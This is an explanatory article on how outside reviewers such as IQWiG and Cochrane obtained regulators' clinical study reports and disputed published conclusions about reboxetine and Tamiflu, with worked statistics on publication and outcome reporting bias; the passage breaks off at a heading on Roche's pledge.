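# Tamiflu, reboxetine and other cases where outsiders obtained regulatory files and disputed the accepted conclusions

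## What a drug company submits and what the public sees

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must persuade a regulator that the drug's benefits outweigh its harms. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and for most new drugs in the European Union it is the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The main evidence comes from randomised trials, in which participants are assigned at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, often a placebo. This evidence goes into the regulatory dossier, which is everything the company submits to the regulator to win or keep approval. Doctors and patients mostly learn about the same trials from medical journals.

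A journal article about a trial runs to roughly ten pages. The company's full account, the clinical study report, often runs to more than a thousand with its appendices. The UCSF Industry Documents Library, in its *Cochrane Review* collection, puts the usual ratio of report length to article length at about 100 to 1. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* (Ferran and Nevitt, 2019) cites ratios between 1 and 8,805 in a sample of 78 reports.

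For decades companies and regulators kept the long reports confidential. Then several outside groups obtained them and disputed conclusions that doctors and governments had accepted, most famously about the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) and the antidepressant reboxetine. Their work raised the question of how often a conclusion drawn from a ten-page journal article still holds after someone reads the thousand-page report. The same question applies to AI developers, which keep much of the evidence for their safety claims private.

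### The documents of one trial

In the first three months of 1998, doctors at 60 primary care and university health centres in the United States gave 629 adults either a placebo or oseltamivir, an antiviral that the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu. *Efficacy and safety of the oral neuraminidase inhibitor oseltamivir* (Treanor, Hayden and colleagues, 2000) reported the results in the journal JAMA. Most doctors knew the trial only through that article, but a trial of this kind produces far more documents.

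The company first writes a protocol that specifies who may join the trial, what each group will receive and which result will count as the main one (the primary outcome). Trial doctors, ethics committees and regulators read it. In the 1990s other readers seldom could, but access has since improved. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that protocols were available for most of the 600 influential trials it covered. Readers can use a protocol to confirm that the plan was made in advance only if they can check its date. *Risk of bias in industry-funded oseltamivir trials* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) examined the reports of 14 trials and found only one protocol that predated enrolment. Earlier versions of the others may well have existed, but they were not in the files.

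Company statisticians write a statistical analysis plan, which settles whose data will count, how to treat missing values and which tests to run. They often finish it while the trial is under way, which does no harm as long as nobody yet knows which patients got the drug. Jefferson and colleagues could not check whether the plans were finished before this was revealed, because none of the reports gave a clear date for the unblinding.

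During the trial, staff record each patient's symptoms, side effects and test results on a case report form. Anything the form has no place for may go unrecorded. A blank form shows what staff asked. The company and the trial sites keep the completed forms, though a regulator may receive or inspect some.

The company then enters the answers in a database of individual participant data, which are the records of each person in the trial rather than group totals. Coders translate free text into standard medical terms, which can lose a good deal of meaning. Ferran and Nevitt describe work by Maund and colleagues on trials of duloxetine for urinary incontinence, in which a patient's "nervous breakdown" became "mental disorder" and "feeling drugged" became "somnolence". Eight adverse events in five patients on duloxetine appeared only in the narratives, the short written accounts of what happened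 to individual patients. Outsiders rarely get the database. Many journals now ask authors for a data-sharing plan, but as Naudet and co-authors argue in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing*, a plan does not ensure that anyone shares the data.

After the trial, the company writes the clinical study report. It follows an outline known as E3, which regulators and industry agreed in 1995 through the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). According to the EMA's page *ICH E3 Structure and content of clinical study reports*, the outline is still in effect. Sections 1 to 15 form the core report and read like a very long article, with an introduction, methods, results and discussion. Section 16 contains the appendices, which include the protocol, the analysis plan, a blank case report form, the randomisation list and patient-by-patient listings.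 In its guidance *E3 Q&As (R1)* (2012), ICH lists the protocol, the statistical methods and the blank form among what a regulator's reviewers always need, though journal readers long did without them.

The reports vary a lot in length. In *Diclofenac Potassium in Acute Postoperative Pain and Dysmenorrhoea*, a 2018 study of a common painkiller, they averaged 181 pages, compared with 13 for the published versions. One complete Tamiflu report came to 8,545 pages, according to Trust the Evidence's *The Story of Influenza Antivirals*, an account by the reviewers who obtained it.

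Even regulators do not always have the whole report. When Jefferson and colleagues asked the EMA for the oseltamivir files, the agency held a full report, with every appendix, for only one trial. Under a policy that took effect in January 2015, the EMA publishes core reports with the protocol, the analysis plan and the blank case report form, but not the patient listings. Ferran and Nevitt note that most of the reports released by November 2017 also had their patient narratives fully blacked out, although the agency had told companies in its guidance to anonymise the narratives and leave them in.

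The regulator's staff write a review of the dossier, and the FDA posts many of its reviews online. These reviews can differ sharply from what companies and journals tell doctors. The FDA approved Tamiflu in 1999, before the JAMA article appeared. It concluded that the trials had not shown that the drug reduced complications of flu, such as pneumonia, and it made Roche say so on the label (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012, *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*).

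Company employees and academic doctors often write the journal article together. In many of the 600 influential trials, only the company's analysts had analysed the data. The authors have only a few pages, so they leave out most of the tables and choose which outcomes to present.

Other researchers then pool the results of several trials into one estimate in a meta-analysis. In 2003 Kaiser and colleagues, with Roche's support, pooled ten of the company's Tamiflu trials and reported fewer complications and fewer hospital admissions. Eight of the ten had never appeared in a journal, so readers could not look them up. Guideline committees and health agencies adopted the result. The committee that shapes American flu policy, the Australian regulator and the EMA all told doctors that Tamiflu would reduce complications. Doshi and colleagues trace most of these statements, perhaps all, to the 2003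 paper. The statements left out the FDA's contrary reading of the same trials.

### Reading a trial's numbers

Disputes over these documents depend on a few statistical terms, which can be explained with an invented trial. In trial A, 200 patients take a flu drug and 200 take a placebo. Twenty patients on the drug and 30 on the placebo develop pneumonia, so the risks are 10% and 15%.

The risk ratio is one risk divided by the other, here 10/15, or 0.67. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The odds ratio is calculated the same way from the odds, which are cases divided by non-cases, and here it is (20/180)/(30/170), or 0.63. The two ratios are similar when an event is rare and differ more when it is common. The drug prevents five cases of pneumonia in every hundred patients, so the number needed to treat, meaning how many people doctors would have to treat to prevent one case, is 20.

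All these figures vary by chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For trial A's risk ratio, the interval runs from 0.39 to 1.13. Because this includes 1, which means no effect, the result does not rule out that the drug does nothing.

Suppose that 20 patients stopped taking the drug early, and that eight of them were among those who developed pneumonia. An intention-to-treat analysis still counts every patient in the group they were randomised to, so the risk ratio stays at 0.67. If an analyst drops the 20, 12 cases remain among 180 patients. The risk ratio falls to 0.44, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.84, and the drug seems to work. Patients who stop a treatment are rarely a random sample of those who started it, so statisticians usually want to see the intention-to-treat result.

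### Two ways for results to go missing

Suppose the company ran three more trials of the same drug, each the same size as trial A.

| Trial | Pneumonia on the drug (of 200) | Pneumonia on placebo (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 30 |
| C | 31 | 30 |
| D | 33 | 30 |

Across all four trials, 104 of 800 patients on the drug and 120 of 800 on placebo had pneumonia. The risk ratio is 0.87, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.11, which is weak evidence that the drug prevents pneumonia. If the company publishes only A and B, readers see 40 cases on the drug and 60 on placebo. They calculate a risk ratio of 0.67, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.97, and conclude that the drug prevents pneumonia. This distortion is called publication bias, and it occurs when trials with favourable results are published more often than others.

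The company could also publish all four trials and produce the same error. If the articles on C and D leave out pneumonia and report only that patients felt better a day sooner, anyone who pools the available pneumonia figures again gets 0.67, although no trial is missing. This is called outcome reporting bias, in which a published trial reports only some of the outcomes it measured, or redefines them. A complete list of trials would expose publication bias but not outcome reporting bias. To catch that, a reader needs the protocols, which show that the investigators planned to count pneumonia.

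*Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) cites an analysis of more than 900 trials supporting the FDA's approval of 90 new drugs. Only 43% of the trials had been published. The paper also cites comparisons of articles with their protocols, which found that researchers had added, dropped or changed primary outcomes in about 40% to 60% of cases. A low publication rate does not prove bias by itself, since researchers also run out of time or interest. But in the surveys of investigators that the paper reviews, negative results were among the most common reasons for never submitting a study. Journals seem less to blame than one might expect, since they had rejected only 6 of 124 unpublished studies in one American follow-up.

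### Who the outside reviewers are

An outside reviewer is a person or organization that examines the evidence but neither produced it nor made the regulatory decision based on it. The best known is Cochrane, an international network of researchers that has no say over drug sales or prices. Its members write systematic reviews, for which they search for every trial on a question, assess each one's weaknesses and pool the results where that makes sense.

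Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG, from its German initials) carries out health technology assessments, in which it judges whether an approved treatment is worth using or paying for. It advises the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what the country's statutory health insurance will reimburse.

A regulator decides whether one product's benefits outweigh its harms for a stated use, and a comparison with placebo may be enough. IQWiG assesses what patients gain from the drug, often compared with existing treatments, and a Cochrane group examines what all the trials together show. A regulator can therefore approve a drug that IQWiG sees no reason to pay for, without either being wrong.

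A company that withholds documents from a regulator risks losing its approval, but companies were free to refuse requests from IQWiG. Wieseler, McGauran and colleagues (2012) explain in *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* that IQWiG would ask a company for a list of all its studies of a drug, pick out the relevant ones and request the full reports. In 16 assessments up to early 2011, IQWiG had clinical study reports for 101 of 268 studies. When the maker of Exubera, an inhaled insulin, would not cooperate, IQWiG asked the EMA for the reports, but the EMA declined to release them without the company's consent.

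In a 2016 survey that Ferran and Nevitt describe, 10% of the responding Cochrane authors had used or requested regulatory documents, and 85% had not considered doing so. Only 156 of about 7,200 people replied, and they were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

### What "overturned" can mean

When people say outsiders overturned a conclusion, they may mean that a published claim was discredited, an official decision changed, or the best estimate of a drug's effect changed. Any of these can happen without the others.

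A review article said that a controlled-release form of the antidepressant paroxetine had succeeded against panic disorder in three well-designed studies. According to McGauran and colleagues, FDA statisticians had judged one of the three strongly positive, one non-significant on its primary outcome and one clearly negative. The statisticians' assessment refutes the claim of three successes, but it gave the FDA no new reason to reconsider the drug, because the agency already had the results.

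The FDA approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) in 1999, and the EMA approved it in 2000. In 2004 its maker, GSK, agreed as part of a lawsuit to post details of its trials online. Between 2005 and 2007 a series of meta-analyses increasingly pointed to heart damage, and in 2010 the EMA suspended the drug. Doshi and colleagues consider the disclosure of unpublished results critical to finding the harm.

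Maund and colleagues pooled four trials of duloxetine for urinary incontinence from their clinical study reports and compared the results with an earlier Cochrane review of published data. The figures differed slightly for outcomes that both analyses covered, and the study reports gave much more detail on particular harms, but both analyses concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the harms. How much a shift in the estimate matters depends on where it starts. The move from 0.67 to 0.87 in the invented trials carries the confidence interval across 1, whereas a move of the same size from 0.30 to 0.50 could still leave clear evidence that the drug works.

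## Unpublished trials and the German assessment of reboxetine

Reboxetine is an antidepressant that Pfizer sells in Europe as Edronax. It acts on noradrenaline, a chemical messenger in the brain, while the more common selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as fluoxetine (Prozac), act on serotonin. British and German regulators approved it in 1997, but it never sold widely. Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues (2010) reported in *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* that it accounted for 6.7 million of the 974 million daily doses of antidepressants prescribed in Germany in 2008, at almost four times the price of an SSRI. Relying on the published trials, Britain's guideline body NICE called the drug "superior to placebo and as effective as other antidepressants".

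In 2005 the Federal Joint Committee asked IQWiG to assess antidepressants for the German insurance system. IQWiG's report covered reboxetine, mirtazapine and bupropion.

### The request for the trials

IQWiG usually asks the company for a list of all its trials, and then for full reports of the relevant ones. It asks for the list first because a company that chose which reports to send could send only the favourable ones. IQWiG also asks the company to sign an agreement that lets IQWiG publish any relevant results that were previously unpublished.

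Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser (2010), three IQWiG employees, explain in *Finding studies on reboxetine* that the institute, unlike other assessment bodies, refuses data marked "commercial in confidence". They give transparency as the reason. IQWiG publishes a draft of each report for anyone to comment on, and commenters could hardly check a conclusion that depended on secret data. The drawback is that IQWiG may have to assess a drug without evidence available to bodies that accept confidential data.

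Pfizer sent IQWiG its European submission documents and a list of published trials. Despite several requests, it did not send a complete list of the unpublished trials. IQWiG's staff learned of some of them from other people's papers. Two earlier pooled analyses, by Ferguson and colleagues and by Papakostas and colleagues, had used trials that no journal had published in full. An employee of the drug's sponsor co-wrote the Ferguson analysis.

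IQWiG's own search found at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients. Six had no full publication, and three more had been published only in part. According to IQWiG's *Bupropion, mirtazapine, and reboxetine in the treatment of depression* (2009), one paper gave results for only the British patients in a multinational trial, another for only a subgroup who had taken cognitive tests, and a third covered only sexual side effects. These gaps left IQWiG with usable data on about 1,600 patients.

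In June 2009 IQWiG concluded that it could not meaningfully assess reboxetine, and that the drug therefore had no proven benefit. It would have reached this verdict whether or not the available trials showed an effect. In the accompanying press release, *Pfizer conceals study data* (IQWiG, 2009), it accused the company of depriving patients and doctors of an informed choice. Pfizer publicly replied that it had supplied "sufficient data". But a drug without proven benefit could lose its insurance coverage, so the verdict gave Pfizer a financial reason to release the data. During the comment period Pfizer submitted a list of trials that it declared complete, along with clinical study reports for all but one of them.

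IQWiG now had 17 relevant trials. Its final report, in November 2009, found no proof that reboxetine helped people with depression and proof that it caused harm. Essex Pharma, the maker of mirtazapine, had also held back data and released it after the draft report. IQWiG's *Antidepressants* (2009) reports that the full evidence for mirtazapine did show a benefit, so a company's reluctance to share its trials did not reliably indicate what they had found.

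### What the complete data showed

Eyding and colleagues, most of them IQWiG staff or consultants on its report, published the main findings in the BMJ in October 2010. They limited the paper to double-blind trials of at least six weeks that compared reboxetine with a placebo or an SSRI in adults with major depression. Thirteen trials with 4,098 patients qualified, and Pfizer's predecessors had sponsored all but one of them.

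Data on 3,033 of the patients, or 74%, were unpublished. Of these patients, 1,549 were in the three trials that journals had published only in part, without the main results. About half of the missing evidence was therefore a case of outcome reporting bias.

All the trials used the Hamilton scale, on which clinicians rate the severity of a patient's depression. A patient "responded" if the score fell by at least half, and was "in remission" if it ended at or below a fixed threshold, usually 10 points. In the seven placebo-controlled trials with remission data, 455 of 1,064 patients on reboxetine (43%) and 413 of 1,058 on placebo (39%) reached remission. The odds ratio was 1.17 (confidence interval 0.91 to 1.51), which is compatible with either a small benefit or none.

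The response results from the eight available trials varied too much to pool under IQWiG's rules. Without trial 091, a small trial of hospital patients, the odds ratio was 1.24 (0.98 to 1.56). British and European regulators later objected to leaving that trial out.

Reboxetine did clearly worse than SSRIs. Remission rates were 46% on reboxetine and 52% on an SSRI, and response rates were 54% and 60%. Both odds ratios were 0.80, with confidence intervals entirely below 1. In five trials the SSRI dose may have been low relative to the reboxetine dose, which would, if anything, have favored reboxetine.

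Four of the trials compared reboxetine with both an SSRI and a placebo. When Eyding and colleagues pooled these trials, the SSRIs beat placebo but reboxetine did not. I find this the most persuasive evidence in the paper. Depression trials sometimes fail to separate an effective drug from placebo, but the SSRI result suggests that this doesn't explain reboxetine's failure.

 

Patients on reboxetine also had adverse events more often than patients on placebo (84% against 72%) and dropped out because of them more often (12% against 6%). They were also more likely to drop out for this reason than patients on fluoxetine (odds ratio 1.79, 1.06 to 3.05). The results against paroxetine, another SSRI, were too inconsistent to pool. Serious adverse events were rare and about equally common in all groups. There were 18 events related to suicide, six on reboxetine, four on placebo and eight on SSRIs,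 but the trials were too short and too small to support conclusions about suicide risk.

Eyding and colleagues concluded that reboxetine was "overall, an ineffective and potentially harmful antidepressant".

### How much the published trials exaggerated

The paper's best-known figure is that published data overestimated reboxetine's benefit over placebo "by up to 115%". It comes from dividing one odds ratio by another.

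Only one of the published trials, trial 014, allowed a comparison of remission on reboxetine and on placebo. Sixty of 126 patients on reboxetine reached remission and 66 did not, so the odds were 60/66. The odds on placebo were 34/94, which gives an odds ratio of 2.51. The odds ratio was 1.06 for the six unpublished trials together and 1.17 for all seven trials. The published odds ratio was therefore 2.51/1.17, or about 2.15, times the complete one, so it was 115% too high. The same calculation for the other outcomes gives the rest of the table.

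| Outcome | Odds ratio, published trials | Odds ratio, all trials | Published figure too high or low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission, against placebo | 2.51 (1.49 to 4.25) | 1.17 (0.91 to 1.51) | +115% |
| Response, against placebo | 2.47 (1.49 to 4.11) | 1.24 (0.98 to 1.56) | +99% |
| Remission, against SSRIs | 0.98 (0.68 to 1.40) | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.96) | +23% |
| Response, against SSRIs | 0.95 (0.66 to 1.38) | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.95) | +19% |
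| Any adverse event, against placebo | 2.67 (0.52 to 13.79) | 2.14 (1.59 to 2.88) | +25% |
| Dropout due to adverse events, against placebo | 0.95 (0.45 to 1.99) | 2.21 (1.45 to 3.37) | −57% |

The percentages are easy to misread because an odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so halving an odds ratio of 2.51 removes most of the effect. In trial 014, remission was 21 percentage points more common on reboxetine than on placebo, but across all seven trials the difference was about 4 points. IQWiG therefore understated its own finding when it told the press in *Law must prescribe obligation to publish all clinical trials* (2010) that the true effect was "only about half the size" of the published one. Turner and colleagues found that published antidepressant trials overstated effects by 32%, but that figure is not directly comparable with the percentages for reboxetine because their study measured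 effects on a different scale.

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. To test this, Eyding and colleagues divided the published odds ratio by the unpublished one, rather than by the ratio for all trials, which includes the published data. For remission against placebo, the result was 2.37 (confidence interval 1.36 to 4.13), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Against SSRIs it was 1.31 (0.86 to 1.99), so chance could explain the gap. The complete data show that reboxetine is worse than SSRIs, but they do not show that the published trials were biased on this point. There may have been too few published trials to detect the difference.

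Doctors who looked to journals for remission rates against placebo were relying on Trial 014, the only one of the 13 trials that the reviewers rated at high risk of bias overall. They gave it this rating because they could not tell how the investigators had randomised patients or kept the treatments concealed.

### The regulators' reply

The BMJ paper worried regulators in countries where reboxetine was on sale. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and a European working party on drug safety reviewed the evidence again and concluded in September 2011 that the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks. MHRA's *Reboxetine* (2011) describes the analysis, which pooled 11 placebo-controlled trials instead of seven and found an odds ratio for response of 1.47 (1.10 to 1.97), a statistically significant benefit.

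Their main complaint concerned trial 091, in which 20 of 27 hospital patients responded to reboxetine and 5 of 25 to placebo, an odds ratio of 11.43. Eyding and colleagues had omitted it as a statistical outlier. In a shorter notice to doctors, also titled *Reboxetine* (2011), the British regulator answered that this was not an adequate reason to leave out a valid study, and pointed out that the German team had kept the trial in its safety analysis.

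The regulators' objection is reasonable, because reviewers who drop a trial for its extreme result can bias the answer, even unintentionally. But the German team had other reasons for leaving trial 091 out of the pooled estimate. Its methods ruled out pooling when I², the share of the variation between trials that goes beyond chance, exceeded 50%, and with trial 091 included it was 67%. The protocol had also named hospital treatment in advance as something that might change the drug's effect. IQWiG's report still includes the trial, as an indication, though not proof, that reboxetine helps hospital patients.

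Besides treating Trial 091 differently, the regulators added three other early trials, two of which lasted four weeks, short of IQWiG's six-week minimum. The MHRA printed the counts for every trial, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. The middle rows below give results from those counts, using the same random-effects method, which allows the true effect to vary between trials.

| Trials pooled | Odds ratio for response |
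|---|---|
| IQWiG's seven | 1.24 (0.98 to 1.56) |
| The seven plus trial 091 | 1.38 (1.00 to 1.89) |
| The regulators' eleven without trial 091 | 1.34 (1.06 to 1.71) |
| The regulators' eleven | 1.47 (1.10 to 1.97) |

Adding only trial 091 makes the result borderline significant, while adding only the other early trials makes it significant. The outlier, trial 091, therefore matters less than the dispute over it suggests, and the choice of a minimum trial length matters about as much. The eleven trials also have an I² of about 64%, so IQWiG would not have pooled them.

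The MHRA calls the German and European results "fairly similar". In both, about 51% of patients responded to reboxetine and 44% to 46% to placebo. The German analysis called the drug ineffective because its confidence interval just included 1, meaning no difference from placebo, while the European review found an interval that just excluded 1 and wrote of "a clear clinical benefit". Neither phrase describes a difference of five to seven percentage points well.

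The two sides hardly disagreed about harms. Eyding and colleagues had counted how often side effects occurred, whereas the regulators checked whether any were missing from the product information and found none. The regulators' efficacy analysis covered only placebo comparisons, so it did not address the finding that reboxetine was worse than SSRIs.

### Hospital patients and severe depression

Both teams suspected that the average hid a real difference between patients. The MHRA's counts support this. In the six trials wholly or mainly in hospital, 56% of patients responded to reboxetine and 38% to placebo, and the pooled odds ratio was 2.24 (1.36 to 3.71). In the five trials wholly or mainly of outpatients, the rates were 49% and 47%, and the odds ratio was 1.10 (0.90 to 1.33).

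The regulators offered several reasons. Hospital staff can make sure patients take their tablets and help them put up with side effects that would make an outpatient stop. People in hospital may also have a different kind of depression. But the hospital trials all ran between 1987 and 1993 and the outpatient trials between 1997 and 2000, so anything else that changed between the two periods could also be responsible.

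Trial 091 is weak support for a large effect. It had only 56 patients, and 57% of those on placebo left early, against 14% on reboxetine. The analysts carried forward the last recorded score of patients who left, so someone who dropped out in the second week was scored before they had had much time to improve. The larger of the two four-week trials is better evidence. In it, 60% of hospital patients responded to reboxetine and 35% to placebo. Eyding and colleagues accepted that it supported an effect in hospital patients, although it was too short for their analysis.

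The regulators put more weight on severity. In two large trials that enrolled patients with a range of severity, severely depressed patients did about 8 percentage points better on reboxetine than on placebo, while those with mild or moderate depression did worse. Chance would rarely produce the difference between these groups seen in the two trials combined. But severity cannot explain the whole pattern. According to the MHRA, patients in almost all the other trials were also severely depressed. Those trials included three of outpatients or mainly outpatients, in which the response rate was 41% on both reboxetine and placebo.

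Reboxetine most likely has some benefit for severely depressed people in hospital and little or none for most outpatients. The regulators considered restricting it to hospitals but decided that this would burden health services too much.

### Other pooled analyses

Some doubts about reboxetine arose without the hidden trials. In 2009, before Pfizer released its data, Cipriani and colleagues published a comparison of 12 newer antidepressants in the Lancet and ranked reboxetine last. They left out placebo-controlled trials and did not use the unpublished reboxetine trials in Pfizer's files. IQWiG considered the ranking unreliable for that reason, although it agreed with the result.

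Researchers who had the unpublished data could still reach the wrong conclusion. Papakostas and colleagues had included the same unpublished SSRI comparisons as Eyding's German team, and reported no significant difference in response, with a risk ratio of 1.08 in favour of SSRIs (0.98 to 1.19). When the German team repeated the calculation, it got 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17), a significant difference. The team could not explain the discrepancy because the earlier paper did not give the number of patients who had responded in each trial.

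In 2018 Cipriani and colleagues published a much larger analysis of 522 trials of 21 antidepressants, this time including placebo comparisons and a good deal of unpublished data. All 21 drugs did better than placebo on response. Reboxetine had the smallest effect, with an odds ratio of 1.37 (1.16 to 1.63), which falls between the German and European estimates. The analysis counts against the claim that reboxetine does nothing and supports the claim that doctors have better drugs to choose from.

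### What the authorities decided

American regulators had seen the problem years earlier. In 1999 the FDA gave reboxetine preliminary approval based on trials conducted mostly outside the United States. Pfizer's predecessor then submitted results from later American and Canadian trials, and in 2001 the FDA refused final approval, citing "a lack of compelling evidence of efficacy". As Wieseler and colleagues point out, neither the new trials nor the refusal changed anything in Europe. No procedure required one regulator to reassess a drug that another had rejected. European reviews after approval concentrated on safety, and because most of the results were unpublished, few people outside the agencies could have raised concerns.

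On 16 September 2010, before the European review, Germany's Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) excluded reboxetine from statutory insurance coverage. Its record of the case, *Zusammenfassende Dokumentation über die Änderung der Arzneimittel-Richtlinie (AM-RL)* (G-BA, 2010), includes the objections it received and its replies.

Pfizer asked for exceptions, including for severe depression and relapse prevention, and quoted IQWiG's own report in support. In one relapse-prevention trial, 22% of patients on reboxetine relapsed, compared with 56% on placebo. The committee replied that IQWiG had called this an indication of benefit, not proof, and that a second trial, in patients whom fluoxetine had not helped, had found no difference. The committee's standard was strict for so large an effect, and relapse prevention was probably Pfizer's best argument. Its case for combining reboxetine with other antidepressants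 was much weaker because it relied on two studies without a control group.

Klaus Rottach, a psychiatrist in Bavaria, wrote that he prescribed antidepressants to more than 500 patients a year and reboxetine to only five, for whom he had no alternative. He predicted at least 100 suicides if patients across Germany had to stop taking it. The committee found no basis for that number and noted that doctors could still prescribe the drug at the insurers' expense in individual cases if they gave medical reasons.

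The German psychiatric society argued that if IQWiG was right, the German regulator had either approved reboxetine wrongly in 1997 or failed to obtain or properly assess the later trials. The G-BA replied that a licence is only a minimum requirement and that insurance law applies a separate test, whether patients benefit. This is legally correct, but it does not answer the society's point, because a drug that works no better than placebo should fail both tests. The regulators in effect answered it with their review a year later.

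Pfizer responded publicly to the BMJ paper by saying that it disclosed its trial results to regulators around the world, according to Pharmafile's *Researchers unearth Pfizer's buried data*. That may well be true, but it would not have helped doctors, guideline committees or IQWiG, who could not read what the regulators held.

The European verdict did not restore German coverage. Pink Sheet's *EU Regulators Contradict Germany's Assessment Of Pfizer Anti-Depressant* described Pfizer's chances of reviving the drug there as doubtful at the time, and in 2019 a notice to doctors in Baden-Württemberg, KVBW's *Prüfticker*, still cited the exclusion. Reboxetine remained in use for depression elsewhere, and Patient.info's *Reboxetin-Tabletten*, a patient leaflet updated in 2023, describes that use. The drug has never been approved in the United States, but Axsome Therapeutics (2026) announced in July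 that the FDA had accepted its application to sell reboxetine for cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle tone that affects many people with narcolepsy. The FDA aims to decide by 1 May 2027.

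## How the Cochrane reviewers obtained the Tamiflu reports

The Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for its Tamiflu trial data in 2009 but did not receive the full reports until 2013. They lacked the leverage that IQWiG had over Pfizer, because they had no say in which drugs health systems paid for and governments had already bought Tamiflu in bulk.

### The claim about complications

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu for a pandemic mainly because they expected it to prevent complications such as pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. Most of the evidence for this came from a Roche-funded analysis by Kaiser, Wat and colleagues (2003), *Impact of oseltamivir treatment on influenza-related lower respiratory tract complications and hospitalizations*. It pooled ten placebo-controlled trials of 3,564 people aged 13 to 97 with a flu-like illness. The favourable results come from the 2,413 who proved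 to have flu.

| Outcome in people with confirmed flu | Placebo | Tamiflu | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest complication leading to antibiotics | 10.3% | 4.6% | 55% |
| The same, in people at higher risk | 18.5% (74 of 401) | 12.2% (45 of 368) | 34% |
| Antibiotics for any reason | 19.1% | 14.0% | 27% |
| Hospital admission for any reason | 1.7% (18 of 1,063) | 0.7% (9 of 1,350) | 59% |

Subtracting the higher-risk patients from the totals leaves complication rates of about 5.3% on placebo and 1.7% on Tamiflu among otherwise healthy people. That is a reduction of about 67%, the figure Roche gave on its global website. In participants without confirmed flu, complications and hospital admissions were about as common on Tamiflu as on placebo.

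The result for hospital admissions was uncertain because it was based on 27 admissions in ten trials. Those counts are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 13% to 82%.

Officials repeated these figures with few reservations. Doshi collected their statements in *Neuraminidase inhibitors* (2009). In its 2005 pandemic plan, the American government said that drugs of this class would cut hospital admissions "by about half" and also reduce deaths, though the abstract of the 2003 paper gives no figures for deaths. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, cited the paper as evidence of a halved risk of pneumonia.

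Roche, however, told visitors to its American website that Tamiflu "has not been proven to have a positive impact" on pneumonia or flu deaths. This matched the label the FDA required. Doshi and colleagues note that the agency had cited Roche in April 2000 for breaking the law by claiming otherwise.

### What governments spent

Before the 2009 pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu, according to a newspaper cited by Doshi and colleagues. Tom Jefferson, who led the Cochrane reviewers, later sued Roche for fraud over the American purchases.

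Britain's National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, reported in 2013 that the Department of Health had spent £424 million on Tamiflu since 2006 and another £136 million on Relenza (zanamivir), a similar drug from GSK that patients inhale. The department wrote off £74 million of the Tamiflu, largely because the health service had kept poor records of how it was stored. pharmaphorum's *Uncovered Tamiflu data shows the drug doesn't work, says Cochrane* gives a round figure of £500 million, which is somewhat high for Tamiflu alone.

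The department had justified the purchase by assuming that Tamiflu would reduce complications and deaths by 40% to 50%. FMLM's *Tamiflu & Relenza trial exposes systemic failures* quotes a parliamentary committee, which traced this assumption to the department's expert advisers and said the evidence for it was limited.

### A reader's comment

Cochrane had helped to spread the claim that Tamiflu reduces the risk of chest complications. Its reviewers had covered flu antivirals since the late 1990s and added the Kaiser analysis to their review in 2006. The 2008 version gave an odds ratio of 0.32 (0.18 to 0.57) for chest complications on Tamiflu compared with placebo.

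In July 2009, a month after the World Health Organization declared H1N1 swine flu a pandemic, Britain's National Institute for Health Research commissioned another update. Jefferson told his colleagues to expect "no new effectiveness data" and to concentrate on side effects. Two days later, on 14 July, the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi submitted a comment through Cochrane's feedback system, which is open to any reader.

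Hayashi had looked up where the odds ratio came from. In the comment, which Cohen (2009) quotes in *Complications*, Hayashi pointed out that the reviewers had taken the conclusion from Kaiser and colleagues without analysing any data themselves. Four of that paper's six authors were Roche employees and a fifth was a paid consultant to the company. The sources for the eight unpublished trials were conference abstracts and proceedings, plus one set of "data on file" at Roche.

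Hayashi also found that in the two published trials, the odds of a complication were 1.81 times as high on placebo as on Tamiflu, which was not a significant difference. In the other eight trials, they were 4.37 times as high. (Cochrane's 0.32 is about 3.1 on this scale.) The benefit therefore came mainly from trials that nobody outside Roche could check.

Neither the journal that published Kaiser's paper nor Cochrane's editors had stopped this. In *Ensuring safe and effective drugs* (2011), Jefferson, Doshi and colleagues accepted that the paper "should never have been included". They had also been inconsistent, because they had left out a similar analysis in which GSK pooled published and unpublished trials of Relenza.

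### Requests to the authors and to Roche

In August 2009 Jefferson wrote to Kaiser and colleagues, who replied that they no longer had the files and that Roche did. He also contacted the academics who were lead authors on the two published trials. One did not answer, and the other also referred him to Roche.

Jefferson wrote to Roche in early September. According to Doshi, a member of the review team, Roche offered the data on 2 October under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement would have made everything Roche disclosed confidential and forbidden Jefferson to disclose "the existence and terms of this Agreement". Doshi says Jefferson asked for clarification the next day and never received it.

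Cochrane, like IQWiG, wants readers to be able to check its conclusions, but a reviewer bound by this agreement could not even have explained why the data were missing.

On 8 October Roche declined to send any of the data, because another group was starting a similar analysis. Jefferson asked why two groups could not use the same reports. Roche did not answer, but on 21 October it unexpectedly emailed seven excerpts of 10 to 17 pages each, which together covered the ten trials. The excerpts were too short for the reviewers to verify the methods or the claims about complications. Roche promised more for the following week, which was after the reviewers' deadline.

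The updated review appeared in the BMJ, a British medical journal, on 8 December 2009. The reviewers no longer counted evidence that they could not examine, so they had dropped the Kaiser analysis. They had found no new evidence against Tamiflu, but they now concluded that they did not know whether it reduced complications.

### The press investigation and Roche's pledge

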